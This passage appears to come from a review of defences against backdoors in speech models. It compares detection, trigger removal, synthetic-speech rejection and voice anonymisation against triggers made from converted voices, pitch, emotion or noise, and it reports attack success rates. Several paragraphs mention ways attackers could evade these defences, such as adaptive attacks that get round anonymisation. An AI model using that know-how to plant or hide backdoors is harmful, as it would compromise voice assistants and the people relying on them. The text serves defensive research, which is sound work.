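The evidence is mixed on whether distorting a triggered clip stops it from activating the backdoor. In the loudspeaker test by Cai's group, most converted commands still activated it, so this kind of distortion would not have changed their target label. Changing the speed might work better if it also shifts the voice's pitch and resonances, because the clip would then sound less like the trigger speaker. The backdoor in RawNet3 may be more fragile than those in command models. The trigger speaker's real voice never activated it, and if it depends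 on traces of the converter, distortions that damage those traces could stop it from activating.

Wang and colleagues also poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than the roughly 1% in most studies of converted voices. The part of LibriSpeech they used has 28,539 recordings by 251 speakers. If they poisoned a fifth of these, about 5,700 recordings would be labelled as the target speaker, compared with an average of 114 per speaker. A network trained on so many poisoned examples may learn a more robust trigger, which would make mixing better at exposing triggered recordings and distortion worse. It is therefore unclear whether STEP would do better or worse with 1% of the data poisoned.

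Wang and colleagues also did not test STEP against attackers who know about it. They argue that deceiving both parts of the detector at once would be difficult, but leave this as an open problem.

### Cleaning the input

A defender can also try to remove the trigger and let the model answer as usual. This spares legitimate users from having their commands rejected by mistake.

*SpeechGuard* sends clips that its detector flags through a second stage, which treats the spectrogram as a grid of cells and deletes those where the trigger is stronger than the speech. A small network learns which cells to delete by training on 100 flagged clips and their clean counterparts. A defender would not normally have a clean version of an attacker's recording, and the paper typically uses clean clips with the same label instead.

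After this treatment, attack success rates fell from at least 97.95% to between 0.35% and 9.38%. The model recognised the spoken word in 86% to 95% of clips that had contained environmental noise or the pulse. Random noise covers more of the spectrogram, so removing it damaged the speech more, and accuracy on those clips was as low as 61%. The treatment also lowered accuracy on clean clips, by 14 to 36 percentage points with the network trained to remove random noise and by 0.6 to 11 points with the other networks.

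Deleting cells can't remove a converted voice, because the trigger and the word occupy the same ones.

Simpler filters have a similar problem. Cai and colleagues consider a defender who removes very high frequencies, very low frequencies and noise from every clip. They argue that this has "minor effects" on a converted voice because conversion changes the whole recording, but they don't measure it. They did test their pitch-based attack without its high-pitched signal, as if a filter had removed it. The attack success rate fell from about 96% to 65% on ten commands and from 97% to 71% on thirty, so the raised pitch, which runs through the whole clip, was enough to activate the backdoor in most cases.

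The argument is plausible, since people can recognise a familiar voice over a telephone line, which carries only a narrow range of frequencies. But a network may rely on details that people don't need. Restricting speech to telephone frequencies considerably weakened the natural-voice backdoor in Whisper-medium, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

Schoof and colleagues tried three other simple treatments on emotional speech. Quantisation rounds each sample of the waveform to a coarser scale, median filtering replaces each sample with the median of its neighbours, and squeezing reduces the sampling rate and then restores it. All three remove fine detail, so they are better suited to triggers made of faint additions to a clip than to an emotion or a voice, which remains recognisable without that detail. Schoof and colleagues call only pruning promising among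 the defences they tested.

### Rejecting synthetic speech

A synthetic-speech detector at the input would look for signs of voice conversion rather than of a backdoor. In the RawNet3 experiment by Ye and colleagues, only converted clips set off the backdoor, so a detector that rejected all converted speech would have blocked every activation. Such a detector would also stop attackers who use a cloned voice to impersonate an enrolled speaker without a backdoor.

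Checking for synthetic speech is more useful when the model is in use than when screening a training set, which may include synthetic clips for good reason. Few legitimate users of a voice assistant or a speaker recognition system need to submit synthetic speech, but a strict detector would lock out those who do, such as people who can't speak and use a device with a synthetic voice.

No published test shows how well this kind of detection works against the attack. Short commands are as hard to judge here as in a training set, and the detector has to judge each one without other clips in the same voice for comparison. It also does not protect against backdoors triggered by real speech, such as a person's natural voice or a sad tone.

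### Changing every speaker's voice

Voice anonymisation alters a recording so that listeners and software can't tell who is speaking. If a system anonymises every clip before the model receives it, the trigger voice should no longer reach the model.

*You Are the Trigger* tested two voice anonymisation methods on transcription models with backdoors triggered by the voices of Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. The McAdams method shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the original recording's rhythm and intonation. ASR-BN generates a new recording of the same words in an entirely different voice. Before anonymisation, the backdoors in Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B worked on roughly 42% to 66% of clips. The McAdams method reduced this to between 3.4% and 12.9%, and ASR-BN reduced it to 0.6% or less. The difference suggests that rhythm and intonation, or whatever else the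 McAdams method leaves intact, can still occasionally activate the backdoor. However, an attacker who prepared for anonymisation got round both methods.

Anonymisation should suit command models, whose task doesn't depend on who is speaking. It is no use for speaker recognition because it removes the information that identifies the speaker. Nobody has tested it on a classifier with a converted-voice backdoor. Such a test would also have to measure how many clean commands the model misclassifies after anonymisation, since even a good voice converter makes some words harder to recognise.

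A defender could limit that loss by using anonymisation only as a check. The system would classify each command twice, once as recorded and once in a different voice. An ordinary "go" should get the same label both times. If the "go" is in the trigger voice, the label should change from "stop" to "go", and the system could then ask the user to repeat the command. Like STEP, this check looks for label changes, but it alters the voice directly and needs only one extra query. It would miss converted clips of the target word, but the backdoor doesn't change the answer for those.
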